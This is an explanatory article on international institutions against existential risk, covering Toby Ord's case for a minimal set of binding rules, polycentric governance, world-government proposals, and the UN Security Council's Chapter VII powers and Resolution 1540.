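# International institutions against existential risk: Security Council reform, a minimal set of binding rules, and world government

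## Existential risk as a problem between states

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The most commonly cited candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Almost all would cross borders, and several could be started by a few people in one or two countries. Proposals for international institutions to prevent such catastrophes range from a reformed UN Security Council, through narrow treaties and specialist agencies, to a single world government. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that a bare minimum of internationally binding rules may be enough.

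Much of the vocabulary comes from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which defines an existential risk as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in MichaelA 2020, *What is existential security?*). Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would a collapse of civilisation with no recovery or a dystopia with no way out. The possibility of dystopia matters here because a badly built world authority could conceivably become one.

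The threshold for an existential risk is high, and even an all-out nuclear war might not meet it. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given about four years after *The Precipice*, Ord knew of no established scientific pathway from a war fought with present arsenals to human extinction, but expected those arsenals to grow. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) also uses a lower threshold, global catastrophic risk, for risks that could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's population. Covid did not reach either threshold.

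### The arithmetic of survival

Existential security is Ord's term for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. The requirement that it stay low matters most, because risk compounds over time. If the chance of catastrophe in each century is r, independent of other centuries, the chance of getting through n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ.

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. This is a considered judgement rather than a measurement, and Ord did not predict that every later century would be as dangerous. If each one were, humanity's chance of survival would be below 50% after four centuries and about 16%, or (5/6)¹⁰, after ten. At a risk of one in a thousand per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be about 99%, but it would fall to about 90% after a hundred centuries and 37% after a thousand.

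Ord works through a case in between, in which the risk falls gradually. At a steady 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, only 5% of the time it has survived so far. If the risk instead starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is about 90.5%, because the risks add up to a finite sum (1% + 0.9% + 0.81% + … = 10%). Ord can therefore speak of a "risk budget" for the whole future. MichaelA points out that the total would also stay low under a steady risk if it were tiny enough. One chance in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

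This is a demanding standard for institutions, because an agreement that holds a risk down for fifteen years and then lapses gives protection only for those fifteen years. But Ord gives some reasons to think that risk can keep falling without ever-growing effort: knowledge and institutions built now go on reducing risk later, and the supply of dangerous new technologies may run out.

The formula also treats r as known, but its true value is uncertain. Suppose the risk per century is either zero or one in three, with even odds. The average is still one in six, yet the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 51% instead of 16%, because there is a 50% chance that there is no risk at all. This kind of uncertainty makes long-term survival look more likely than compounding the average risk implies, but the average risk for the present century is still one in six.

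### Safety as a public good

Economists call a benefit a public good if no one can be excluded from it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. A lower chance of human extinction is one of the purest examples, but a country can lose by paying for it alone. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world, spread evenly over its people. A country with 4% of the world's population would receive $4 billion of that benefit, so it would lose $6 billion by funding the measure itself, even though the world as a whole would gain $90 billion. Many of those who would benefit from lower existential risk are not yet born and can't contribute.

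Conversely, a country that pursues a dangerous technology keeps most of the gain but shares the danger with the rest of the world. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does best by leaving the effort to others, even though all would be better off if everyone contributed. Rhodes and Kemp conclude that international law on climate change and nuclear weapons has largely failed to deal with this problem.

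Some global risks can be reduced without every country's help. One competent space agency could deflect an asteroid and protect the whole planet. Climate change depends on total greenhouse gas emissions, so a large cut in one country can make up for a small one elsewhere. But good practice in a thousand laboratories does not make up for a lethal pathogen leaking from one more. Containment is therefore close to what economists call a weakest-link good, whose level depends on whoever contributes least. Covid may be an example. Ord describes credible investigations of its origin as about evenly split on whether it escaped from a laboratory. If it did, people at a single site may have caused more than 25 million deaths.

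A hypothetical case shows how much the risk of a global catastrophe depends on the number of states able to cause one. If each of the 193 UN member states had an independent 0.1% chance per year of starting a catastrophe, the yearly risk to the world would be 1 − 0.999¹⁹³, or about 18%. If only nine states were capable of it, the present number of nuclear-armed states, the yearly risk would be about 0.9%.

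Keeping the number of capable states small therefore helps enormously, but not enough. A yearly risk of 0.9% compounds to about 59% over a century, and to bring nine states down to a combined one in a thousand per century, each would have to hold its own risk to roughly one in 900,000 per year. The weakest link also limits what the other states can achieve. If eight of the nine became perfectly safe and the ninth ran a yearly risk of 1%, the world's risk would still be 1%. A minimal set of rules might therefore need to constrain only a handful of states, but those would include the most powerful ones, and leaving out even one could undo the benefit of constraining the others.

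The 18% figure assumes that states fail independently. If each state's yearly chance of failure stays at 0.1%, the world's yearly risk can be anywhere from 0.1%, if all 193 states would fail in the same years, to 19.3%, if no two ever would, so 18% is close to the worst case. A more serious problem is that fear and rivalry change each state's chance. Ord recalls that after Russia invaded Ukraine, talk of nuclear retaliation grew harsher in both Washington and Moscow, and nuclear readiness went up. He describes a similar mechanism in AI, where developers who race each other have a reason to cut corners on safety. An agreement can have the opposite effect and lower everyone's risk at once.

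The number of capable parties can also grow. In biotechnology, people with less skill and more basic laboratories can soon repeat the latest techniques, and Ord expects language models to speed this up unless developers remove the relevant abilities from them. The number of capable people is therefore what matters in this field, and a government can answer for them only to the extent that it can monitor and restrain them.

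### Which bodies cover which risks

The rest of this section uses four terms from international law. Sovereignty is the principle that a state is the highest legal authority on its own territory and generally takes on obligations to others only by consent. A treaty is a written agreement between states that legally binds those that join it. Ratification is the formal act by which a state confirms that it accepts a treaty as binding, often after a vote in its legislature. An international agency is a standing organisation that states create, usually by treaty, with its own staff and only the powers they give it.

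International rules usually bind only the states that consent to them, but there are exceptions. For example, states accept the 1925 ban on using chemical and biological weapons in war as customary law, so it binds even those that never joined the later conventions. Reliance on consent has produced a patchwork of rules, which Rhodes and Kemp mapped hazard by hazard in 2019. The table outlines these rules as of late 2026.

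| Risk | Main international body | Main binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | International Atomic Energy Agency (inspections); UN Security Council | Non-Proliferation Treaty; no limit on the size of US and Russian arsenals |
| Biological weapons | No agency, only a small support unit | Biological Weapons Convention, without inspections |
| Pandemics | World Health Organization | International Health Regulations |
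| Climate change | UN climate secretariat | Framework Convention (1992); Paris Agreement (2015) |
| Asteroid impact | UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, with expert networks | None specific to asteroids |
| Advanced AI | None with authority over its development | None aimed at catastrophic risk |

The nuclear situation has worsened since the survey. Rhodes and Kemp credited arms control with notable reductions in arsenals, though not to a level likely to rule out a nuclear winter, in which the aftermath of a war causes harvests to fail worldwide. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, those of the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range weapons (Drozdenko, *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's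 Next?* (2026) records that the expiry left the two countries with no legally binding limits for the first time in many decades, and with no negotiations under way on a replacement.

According to a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, the loss of the ceiling also meant the loss of the treaty's verification system, which gave each side a view of the other's forces, and of a regular channel for discussing them. Without these, planners on both sides have more reason to assume the worst. Vladimir Putin had proposed in September 2025 that both countries keep observing the limits for a year, but that would have been a pledge with no legal force.

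The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, remains in force, but its members have failed to agree on an outcome at three consecutive review conferences. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the latest deadlock, in May 2026, to a dispute over Iran. On 19 November, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply.

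Biological weapons are covered by the broadest law but the weakest institutions. The Biological Weapons Convention bans their development and stockpiling outright but has no verification system; an attempt to negotiate one failed in the early 2000s. When Rhodes and Kemp wrote, the convention's support unit had three staff, while the agency that oversees the chemical weapons ban had about 500, including inspectors, and some €70 million a year. A working group has spent four years on proposals to strengthen the convention, including its compliance and verification. After its August 2026 session, the group had five negotiating days left to finish its report for the 2027 review conference, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

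On paper, the world is better prepared for natural outbreaks than it was in 2019. In May 2025 the World Health Organization's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding. It does not bind anyone yet, because states cannot sign or ratify it until they have agreed on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and treatments that come from studying them. Member states now aim to finish the annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May 2027*, 2026). The United States left the WHO in January 2026. Governments may also have missed their best chance to act, since Ord concluded from Covid that unity against a common threat lasts a few months before old divisions return.

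Climate change has far more institutions than most of the other risks, but they are mostly not designed for the extreme outcomes that matter for extinction risk. Rhodes and Kemp found that they focus on average outcomes and have no mechanism for responding rapidly to a looming tipping point. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. The extreme outcomes do look less likely than they did. Emissions are running well below the worst of the standard scenarios, and the UN's climate science panel has narrowed its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord points out that human effort helped keep emissions down, but that the narrower range comes from learning more about how the climate behaves, not from any treaty.

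States cooperate better on asteroids than on other existential risks. Space agencies and astronomers share data openly, look for threatening objects, plan how to deflect them, and report to a UN committee open to every member state. Yet a catastrophic impact is among the least likely of these risks. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that globally catastrophic impacts happen about once in several hundred thousand years and super-volcanic eruptions about once in 17,000 years, but no global organisation has a mandate for volcanic risk. Part of the explanation must be that nobody knows how to stop an eruption. Cooperation on asteroids is also cheap, and no government has to give up a weapon or an industry for it.

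In 2019 Rhodes and Kemp found that the development of human-level machine intelligence was "ungoverned" internationally and that companies and expert groups were filling the gap as they saw fit. The UN General Assembly has since set up a scientific panel on AI, but the panel can only advise. According to The Korea Times, Donald Trump said at Shenzhen that he and Xi Jinping agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing.

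No international body is responsible for existential risk as a whole. Rhodes and Kemp found none with the power to coordinate responses to global catastrophes, or even to watch for new ones, and none has gained that power since. The UN's office for disaster risk reduction concentrates on smaller natural disasters. A campaign to give the UN an ombudsman for future generations failed at the Rio+20 conference in 2012. The Security Council has the widest relevant mandate, but it covers only dangers that arise from conflict.

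## The range of institutions and the argument for a bare minimum of rules

Proposals for filling this gap differ in scope, the number of subjects a body governs, and in authority, the extent to which it can make states act against their wishes. A body with little authority can only share information or make recommendations. A body with more can write rules for the states that agree to them and inspect whether those states comply. A body with the most authority can impose rules on states that never agreed to them, use force against those states, or take dangerous materials from them.

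An institution's range of subjects and its power to bind states can vary separately, so the two scales don't form a single line from loose cooperation to world government. The UN General Assembly can discuss almost any subject but can only make recommendations, except on the UN's own budget and internal affairs. The Security Council deals mainly with international peace and security, where it can make decisions that bind every member state.

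| Proposal | Scope | Authority over states |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric networks | Wide in total, narrow for each body | Mostly persuasion, shared standards and national law |
| Stronger existing treaties | One subject each | Binding on states that join, sometimes with inspections |
| Reformed Security Council | Peace and security, perhaps extended to other catastrophic threats | Binding on all members, with sanctions or force |
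| New agencies with binding powers | One technology or hazard each | Binding rules and inspections; direct control in some designs |
| Constitution for humanity | Threats to humanity's future | Above national law, but only on those threats |
| World federation | All problems that nations cannot handle alone | General law-making power on those problems |
| Unitary world state | Everything | Complete |

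The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes an arrangement with a very narrow scope but a great deal of authority. He considers both anarchy between states and a powerful world government dangerous. His remedy, as Cabrera summarises it in an interview with him, is to move control of nuclear weapons to the global level. A global agency might, for example, hold part of the launch codes and release them only under agreed conditions. The agency would have no say over taxes, trade or schools, but a nuclear-armed state could no longer decide alone to fire its weapons. Deudney is pessimistic about this happening and suggests that it may take a nuclear war first.

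World federalists want a much wider but still limited scope. *World federalism and EA*, a forum post that draws on the website of the Young World Federalists, describes their principle of subsidiarity, under which each decision goes to the lowest level of government that can deal with it effectively. Nations would therefore keep running national affairs, whereas a unitary world state would reserve no decisions for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* contrasts all such plans with "global governance", which gives a larger role to civil society and other non-state actors and deliberately avoids coercive central power. Polycentric networks are a form of global governance.

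A constitution for humanity is harder to place on the range of institutions, because a constitution can be short or long and need not create a state. *The World's Constitution*, for instance, proposes a global order that does not scale up the model of the national state. The constitution Ord has in mind would protect humanity's future and do little else.

### Ord's proposal

In *The Precipice*, Ord notes that "world government" can mean very different things. It can mean a world in which nations keep their own governments but can no longer wage war on one another. It can also mean a homogenised world with a single point of control, which Ord thinks might increase existential risk by leading to a global tyranny or a permanent commitment to bad values. Ord guesses that the world would do better with only the binding constraints needed to stop actors in one or two countries from endangering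 everyone. He suggests that a constitution for humanity might contain these constraints and provide for their funding and enforcement.

The "bare minimum" refers to the number of rules, not their strength. Ord would keep the scope of global authority very small, but within that scope it would have to be stronger than almost anything in present international law. It would have to be able to stop any government from running a forbidden programme.

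The reference to one or two countries also leaves out some risks. Natural hazards are the less important omission. Ord told Greenberg (2021), in *How can we save the world?*, that they carry an existential risk of about one in 10,000 per century, against one in six from all sources. Climate change, which depends on emissions from many countries, is more serious. Ord said in an interview with Andy Fitch that climate change strains international relations, making other dangers harder to handle, and that this matters even more than its direct existential risk. So even if a minimal set of rules of this kind worked perfectly, other institutions would still have to deal with a major source of danger.

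In the Fitch interview, Ord also estimated that perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century would disappear if war between great powers were ruled out. He puts the total risk at one in six, so this would lower it from about 16.7% to 15%. The estimate was off the cuff, but it implies that even the milder form of world government would fall far short of existential security if it only kept the peace. The remaining risk comes largely from technologies that people could misuse or lose control of in peacetime.

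Most of the recommendations in the appendix to *The Precipice* call for less authority than a constitution would. Ord wants to raise the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention from $1.4 million to $80 million and give it the power to investigate suspected breaches. He wants each major power to appoint a senior official to watch for existential risks over the next 20 years. He also suggests exploring whether to make it an international crime to deliberately or recklessly impose a risk of human extinction. Such a law would apply to individual scientists, executives and ministers as well as to states.

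Ord returned to the subject in a two-page essay in *A new uncertainty complex* (2022), a chapter of UNDP's Human Development Report. He compares present dangers such as nuclear war to fires that need putting out, and argues that humanity must also create the equivalent of fire brigades and fire-safety codes. An institution with that job would need foresight, trust, the ability to coordinate, and buy-in.

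Foresight means seeing risks early enough to avoid them or prepare for them. Ord thinks the institution should be at the forefront of forecasting, where researchers have become much better at assigning accurate probabilities to future events. But forecasters learn this skill from questions that resolve often, such as those about elections and economic figures, and nobody can check a forecaster's record on human extinction. Ord accepted a version of this point when he told Fitch that estimates of existential risk must rest on the best available evidence and reasoning instead of repeated trials.

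The public and the elites of many countries would have to trust such an institution. Ord's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which tries to set out the scientific consensus neutrally and openly, with input from all nations. But the panel only reports on evidence, and a body that could shut down a country's laboratory would need much more trust.

Every nation has an interest in avoiding an existential catastrophe, but the institution would need to coordinate them because the burdens of avoiding one fall unevenly. A ban on a technology, for example, most hurts the country that leads in it. Any workable scheme would therefore probably have to compensate the countries that lose out or offer them something they want in return.

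Buy-in would have to be strong enough for nations to give up some sovereignty, and Ord wrote in 2022 that there was not enough of it. He hoped this might change over years or decades, or suddenly after a crisis, as when the Second World War led to the United Nations. Such a crisis would have to be a near miss or a smaller disaster, because humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe. Buy-in would also have to last. Ord points to national constitutions as proof that institutional constraints can hold for hundreds of years. A few have lasted that long, but *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) puts the average lifespan of a constitution since 1789 at only 19 years.

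### The argument in four premises

Ord does not lay out the case for a bare minimum step by step, but it appears to need four premises:

1. Voluntary restraint will not reliably prevent catastrophes that a few actors can cause.
2. The world can make rules that bind states, and enforce them, without a general government.
3. The activities that need such rules are few and identifiable.
4. A general world government would add more danger than safety.

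The conclusion is that institutions can best achieve existential security through a minimal set of binding constraints on those few activities, without a general world government.

If premise 1 is false, then pledges, professional norms and informal networks would be enough, and states would give up sovereignty for nothing. If premise 2 is false, the minimal set would be only aspirational, and the choice would be between a world government and living with the risk. The 2025 international law article *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* examines whether states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI as a possible existential threat. It draws on the precautionary principle, under which regulators respond to uncertain dangers without waiting for conclusive evidence of harm. Even if that obligation exists, it would leave each government to decide what to forbid, with nobody to check its decision.

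Premise 3 could fail in two ways. The dangerous activities might be so numerous that the list of rules kept growing until whoever enforced it was effectively a world government. Or they might be few but impossible to identify in advance, in which case someone would need a standing power to add new rules, and states would be agreeing to constraints they had not seen. Even a small set of rules could be extremely intrusive if it covered activities that almost anyone could carry out. A law against making one particular pathogen is a single short rule, but if the work needed only a garage and cheap equipment, enforcing it could mean watching everybody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued for taking this possibility seriously. A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* stresses that Bostrom says mass surveillance would be necessary only if a technology let a single malicious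 user kill billions.

If premise 4 is false, a minimal set might still work, but it would no longer be the best option, because a world government could enforce the same rules and also deal with climate change and war. A world government should be compared with the present system plus a few strong rules, because it might be safer than the present system alone and still be more dangerous than that combination. *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of world government, argues that most large existential risks would be easier to handle under one, "or at least greater global coordination", but that a stable global tyranny would itself be an existential risk. If better coordination alone would bring most of the benefit, a general government would add only a little safety, which may not justify the extra danger.

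The size of that danger depends on the kind of government. Yunker (2015), in *New Thinking on an Old Dream*, argues that limits on a federal world government would make tyranny much less likely. Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points to the example that freer countries set for less free ones, which formal limits might not protect. With no other states to learn from or compete with, a world government could stagnate even if it began well.

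A world government could also arise without a treaty. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the organisation that first develops AI with general human-level abilities could become one in practice. It finds this more likely for a government-led project than for a private company, which its own government could take over. If premise 4 is true, one purpose of the minimal set of rules might be to prevent that outcome.

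### Whether voluntary restraint is enough

Ord's general reason for accepting premise 1, as he put it to Greenberg, is that people who can cause only local havoc need only local government, but once their powers can cause havoc everywhere, some ability to manage those powers on a world scale becomes essential. This does not show that the management has to be binding. Scientists, companies and states sometimes hold back without any legal duty to do so, and the dispute is over whether they do this reliably enough.

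Biologists have tried voluntary restraint several times. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The pause lasted about a year and allowed time for a public debate, but the researchers themselves decided when to end it.

Norms worked less well for human gene editing. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies from edited embryos until researchers had dealt with the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Less than three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. Almost the whole field condemned this, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. But one scientist out of thousands was enough to break the norm, and he was punished only afterwards, which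 could be too late in the case of a lethal and highly contagious pathogen.

A norm can also fail when everyone means well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose ten groups each decide independently whether a dangerous experiment is safe enough to run, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In effect, the most optimistic group decides. The paper proposes a norm of deferring to the collective judgement, which could help a great deal among scientists who know of one another's work and accept the norm, but would not stop a group that works in secret.

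Commercial DNA synthesis has a similar weak point. Many of the large companies that make DNA to order voluntarily check whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen, but a customer they turn away can try a company that does not check. In the appendix to *The Precipice*, Ord recommends screening all DNA synthesis and proposes international regulation only if self-regulation cannot achieve full coverage. This is a sensible way to apply premise 1, because voluntary screening may cover most of the market quickly and cheaply, and the case for a binding rule depends on the companies it cannot reach.

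The best evidence against premise 1 probably comes from nuclear testing. The 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear tests has never entered into force, yet only North Korea is known to have tested in the first quarter of this century. But restraint was unusually easy in this case. The established powers had already run hundreds of tests, and they could maintain their weapons with computer models and small experiments. A worldwide network of sensors would very likely have detected any militarily useful explosion. And the world could survive an exception, as it survived North Korea's six tests. An earlier voluntary pause began in 1958, when the arms race was moving quickly and testing had more military value, and it lasted less than three years before the Soviet Union resumed testing.

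Climate policy is a limited test of the argument. Eco-Business' *The world lost the climate gamble* argues that voluntary mechanisms have undermined the Paris Agreement, since the goal of staying well below 2°C is legally binding but the actions in each country's plan are not. But it also counts the earlier Kyoto Protocol as a failure, and Kyoto set binding targets for rich countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was far from meeting its target. So the climate record casts at least as much doubt on premise 2 as on voluntary restraint. Besides, premise 1 concerns catastrophes that a few actors can cause, and no small group of laboratories or companies could cause climate change alone.

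Premise 1 therefore looks true where a single failure is enough for catastrophe and would be hard to detect in advance. It is weaker where violations are visible and bring little advantage. Engineered pathogens are close to the worst case, because a laboratory that makes them can look like any other laboratory and need not belong to a government.

### The case for polycentric governance

Polycentric governance is rule-making by many overlapping bodies with no single authority above them. Its best-known theorist is Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described shared resources that local users had managed for centuries, including Swiss alpine meadows, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation systems. These cases contradicted the assumption of many economists that people who share a pasture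 or a fishery will ruin it unless someone owns it or a government controls it. The groups that succeeded knew who was entitled to use the resource, fitted their rules to local conditions, watched one another, and punished first offences lightly and repeated offences more severely.

Ostrom applied these ideas to a global problem in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009). Cities, companies and households need not wait for a world treaty, because cutting emissions often brings them direct benefits, such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills. Their separate efforts also serve as experiments, and others can copy whatever works. Ostrom acknowledged that polluting industries can move to places with weaker rules, that some claimed reductions are not real, and that some people will still leave the effort to others.

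Defenders of premise 1 can accept nearly all of this. The villages in *Governing the Commons* relied on monitoring and penalties that applied to every user, not on goodwill. Ostrom's cases show that people can make and enforce binding rules without a ruler above them, which supports premise 2. They offer less support for purely voluntary restraint. It is also uncertain how well this applies to the nuclear powers, which are few enough to monitor one another but much harder to punish than a villager who overgrazes a shared pasture.

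Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A Safe Governance Space for Humanity*, treat global catastrophic risks, and the world that has to govern them, as complex adaptive networks, meaning systems of many linked parts that keep adjusting to one another. In such a network, a small change in one place can cascade until the whole system changes abruptly. This gives some support to polycentric governance, because many bodies with local knowledge are more likely to notice where trouble starts than a single authority with one model of the world. A single authority's mistakes can also spread through everything it controls. But cascades are also a reason for common minimum standards, since a failure in the least careful part of a network can reach all the others.

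Others defend polycentric governance on grounds of legitimacy. *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, a reply to Ord's UN essay, objects to his emphasis on large global institutions and argues that the necessary trust has to grow upwards from communities, because political elites cannot create it by themselves. This is a fair criticism of any plan that only diplomats have discussed. Public support could well persuade a government to accept inspections, though the inspectors would still need legal access to the site.

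No single authority runs the present system, so it might seem to be a test of polycentric governance. Rhodes and Kemp call it "fragmented and insufficient". The Swedish Global Challenges Foundation's *Conclusion* gives the example of a possible collapse of the Atlantic currents that help keep northern Europe warm, and finds no governance mechanism for it comparable to those for some less likely catastrophes. A supporter of Ostrom could rightly reply that neglect is not polycentric governance, which requires bodies that do the work and take account of one another. But this also means that a good polycentric system does not appear on its own.

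### One central body or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other international regimes to compare one central body for AI with several separate ones. A central body has more political weight and can stop policies from contradicting each other. It also makes participation cheaper, which matters for poorer states, since a small foreign ministry can send staff to one organisation more easily than to a dozen.

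But central bodies are slow to create and change. In the trade talks of 1947, about twenty countries agreed on large tariff cuts within a year. The round that began in 1986 took over seven years and involved more than 120 countries by the end. Central bodies are also brittle, because if the only institution fails or falls under the control of a few interests, there is no other to fall back on. Finally, strict rules drive some states away, so bodies that include every state tend to have weak rules.

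A fragmented system lets states take an issue to whichever forum suits them. Cihon and colleagues treat this as a danger in some cases and an advantage in others. In the 1980s, for example, rich countries moved much of the negotiation over patents and copyright from a specialised UN agency into trade talks, where they had more leverage. Many poorer countries disliked the outcome, but the rules became far easier to enforce. Cihon and colleagues conclude that much depends on how a central body is designed, and that a bad one, once entrenched, could be worse than fragmentation.

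A minimal set of rules avoids part of this trade-off. If only a few states can carry out the dangerous activity, an agreement needs only those states as members, so it can be strict without being broad. Negotiation is also likely to be faster among nine governments than among 193. This advantage shrinks as a technology spreads. Once a hundred countries can do something dangerous, the agreement needs all of them, and states again have to choose between strict rules and full membership.

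Polycentric governance has two further weaknesses when the catastrophe is irreversible. First, nobody has the authority to make the weakest link improve. Second, Ostrom's method depends on trying many things and keeping what works, but Ord told Fitch that existential risks do not allow humanity to learn from its mistakes in this way, because there would be no next time. Polycentric bodies can still learn from smaller accidents, such as a laboratory infection that stays in one building, if someone reports them. But they cannot find out by experiment which safety rule is too weak to prevent extinction.

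These objections apply more to some risks than to others. Vision of Earth, a website on global governance, sorts existential risks by how much cooperation each needs and suggests that mass cooperation without an explicit structure might be enough for some. Many independent efforts can work well for asteroid defence and fairly well for cutting carbon emissions, because neither depends on the weakest contributor.

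The same is not true of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space. One large country might be able to start it alone and affect everyone's climate, so polycentric governance could work for emissions but not for this proposed remedy. Nuclear weapons also call for binding limits on the few states that have them or could soon build them. Local initiatives do not control these weapons, though they may change opinion inside those states.

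Biology needs both approaches. Many laboratories and health agencies that share data will probably detect a natural outbreak sooner than one central office would. Preventing the deliberate or careless creation of a pandemic pathogen requires a minimum standard that binds every country and company, although national regulators could do most of the daily enforcement. For AI, the choice of approach depends largely on how many organisations can build the most dangerous systems. While only a few can, an agreement among their home governments could cover nearly all of them. If the cost of building such systems falls far enough, AI will resemble biology, with too many possible sources of failure for a treaty among a few governments to control.

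## The UN Security Council and its reform

The Security Council can already bind every UN member state, including those that object. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. The Council is probably the best evidence for premise 2, that the world can make and enforce rules on states without a general government. It has ordered a country to give up its weapons programmes and has made law for the whole world, but it has never ordered a permanent member to disarm.

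### From a threat to an order

The Council's authority rests on Article 25 of the UN Charter, in which member states agree to "accept and carry out" its decisions. Chapter VII sets out the Council's strongest powers as a series of steps.

Suppose a laboratory in a small country is making a pathogen that could kill millions of people, and the government refuses to close it. The Council would first have to determine, under Article 39, that there was a threat to the peace. It could then call on the government, under Article 40, to suspend the work temporarily. Article 41 would allow it to order every UN member to take measures short of force, such as cutting off trade, flights, communications or diplomatic relations. If those measures failed, or the Council thought they would, Article 42 would allow it to use air, sea or land forces. Under Article 27, each of these decisions needs at least nine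 of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it.

The government could not protect the laboratory by calling it an internal affair, because the Charter's bar on UN intervention in a state's domestic matters does not apply to enforcement under Chapter VII. It could not rely on another treaty either, because Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those under any other international agreement. In 1992, Libya argued at the International Court of Justice that an aviation treaty entitled it to try two of its own nationals for the Lockerbie bombing. By the time the court ruled, the Council had ordered Libya to hand them over. The court declined to protect Libya from that order because, on a preliminary view, Article 103 gave the order priority over the treaty.

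The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", so in practice the phrase covers whatever the Council agrees it covers. In *Untied Nations?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2025) describes how the Council interpreted the phrase more and more flexibly in the decade after the first Iraq war. Under the Charter's text, the Council could apply the phrase to a virus or a computer program.

The Council used these powers most fully against Iraq. It condemned the invasion of Kuwait within hours in August 1990 and later authorised a coalition to reverse it by force. In April 1991 it required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and it sent inspectors to supervise their destruction. These demands are close to what a minimal set of rules would require. But Iraq had just lost a war against the United States and its allies, and few governments will be in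 such a weak position.

The Council also has no troops of its own. Under Article 43, states were supposed to promise it forces in advance, but as Chesterman points out, none ever did. The Council can only authorise willing states to act, so its military power depends on whether some strong country wants to lead.

### Resolution 1540 and the Council as lawmaker

In 2004 the Security Council came closer to legislating. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had confessed that February to selling nuclear technology abroad, and existing treaties dealt mainly with governments, not with smugglers or terrorists. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) requires every state to pass and enforce laws that forbid any non-state actor to make, acquire, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts and financing. States have to secure the relevant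 materials, police their borders and control exports. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII, these requirements bound every UN member at once, without ratification by national parliaments.

Resolution 1540 took little time by the standards of arms control. According to *Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, George W. Bush announced the idea at the UN in 2003, and an American draft circulated among the five permanent members from December. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004. The current talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention have already taken far longer.

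One of the critics' three legal objections was that the Charter's drafters meant Chapter VII as a kind of police power for particular crises, not for general rules with no end date. Defenders of the resolution reply that Article 39 covers "any threat to the peace" and that the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples. The Council had also imposed a similar rule in 2001, when it required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism.

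Another objection was that fifteen states could now impose treaty-like duties on everyone else without their consent. This worried India and Pakistan, which had both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A clause in the resolution partly addresses the concern by leaving unchanged the rights and duties of parties to the existing weapons treaties. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, voted for the resolution despite its doubts.

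The remaining objection, which is harder to answer, is that the five permanent members can veto any law that would constrain them, so Council legislation will tend to bind other states or private individuals more than it binds them. Resolution 1540, for example, defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so it does not restrict government weapons programmes. The resolution probably could not have succeeded otherwise, but this is a large omission for existential risk.

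Compliance with the resolution has been mixed. The resolution set up a committee to receive reports but no inspectorate. It asked states to report within six months, and by March 2026, almost 22 years later, 185 of the 193 UN members had done so at least once, according to Security Council Report (2026), an independent research organisation. A report is weak evidence of compliance, since a government can describe a law that nobody enforces. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, records that at a briefing in 2026 all Council members still considered the resolution a central pillar of non-proliferation, though several noted persistent challenges. The next full review is due by December 2027.

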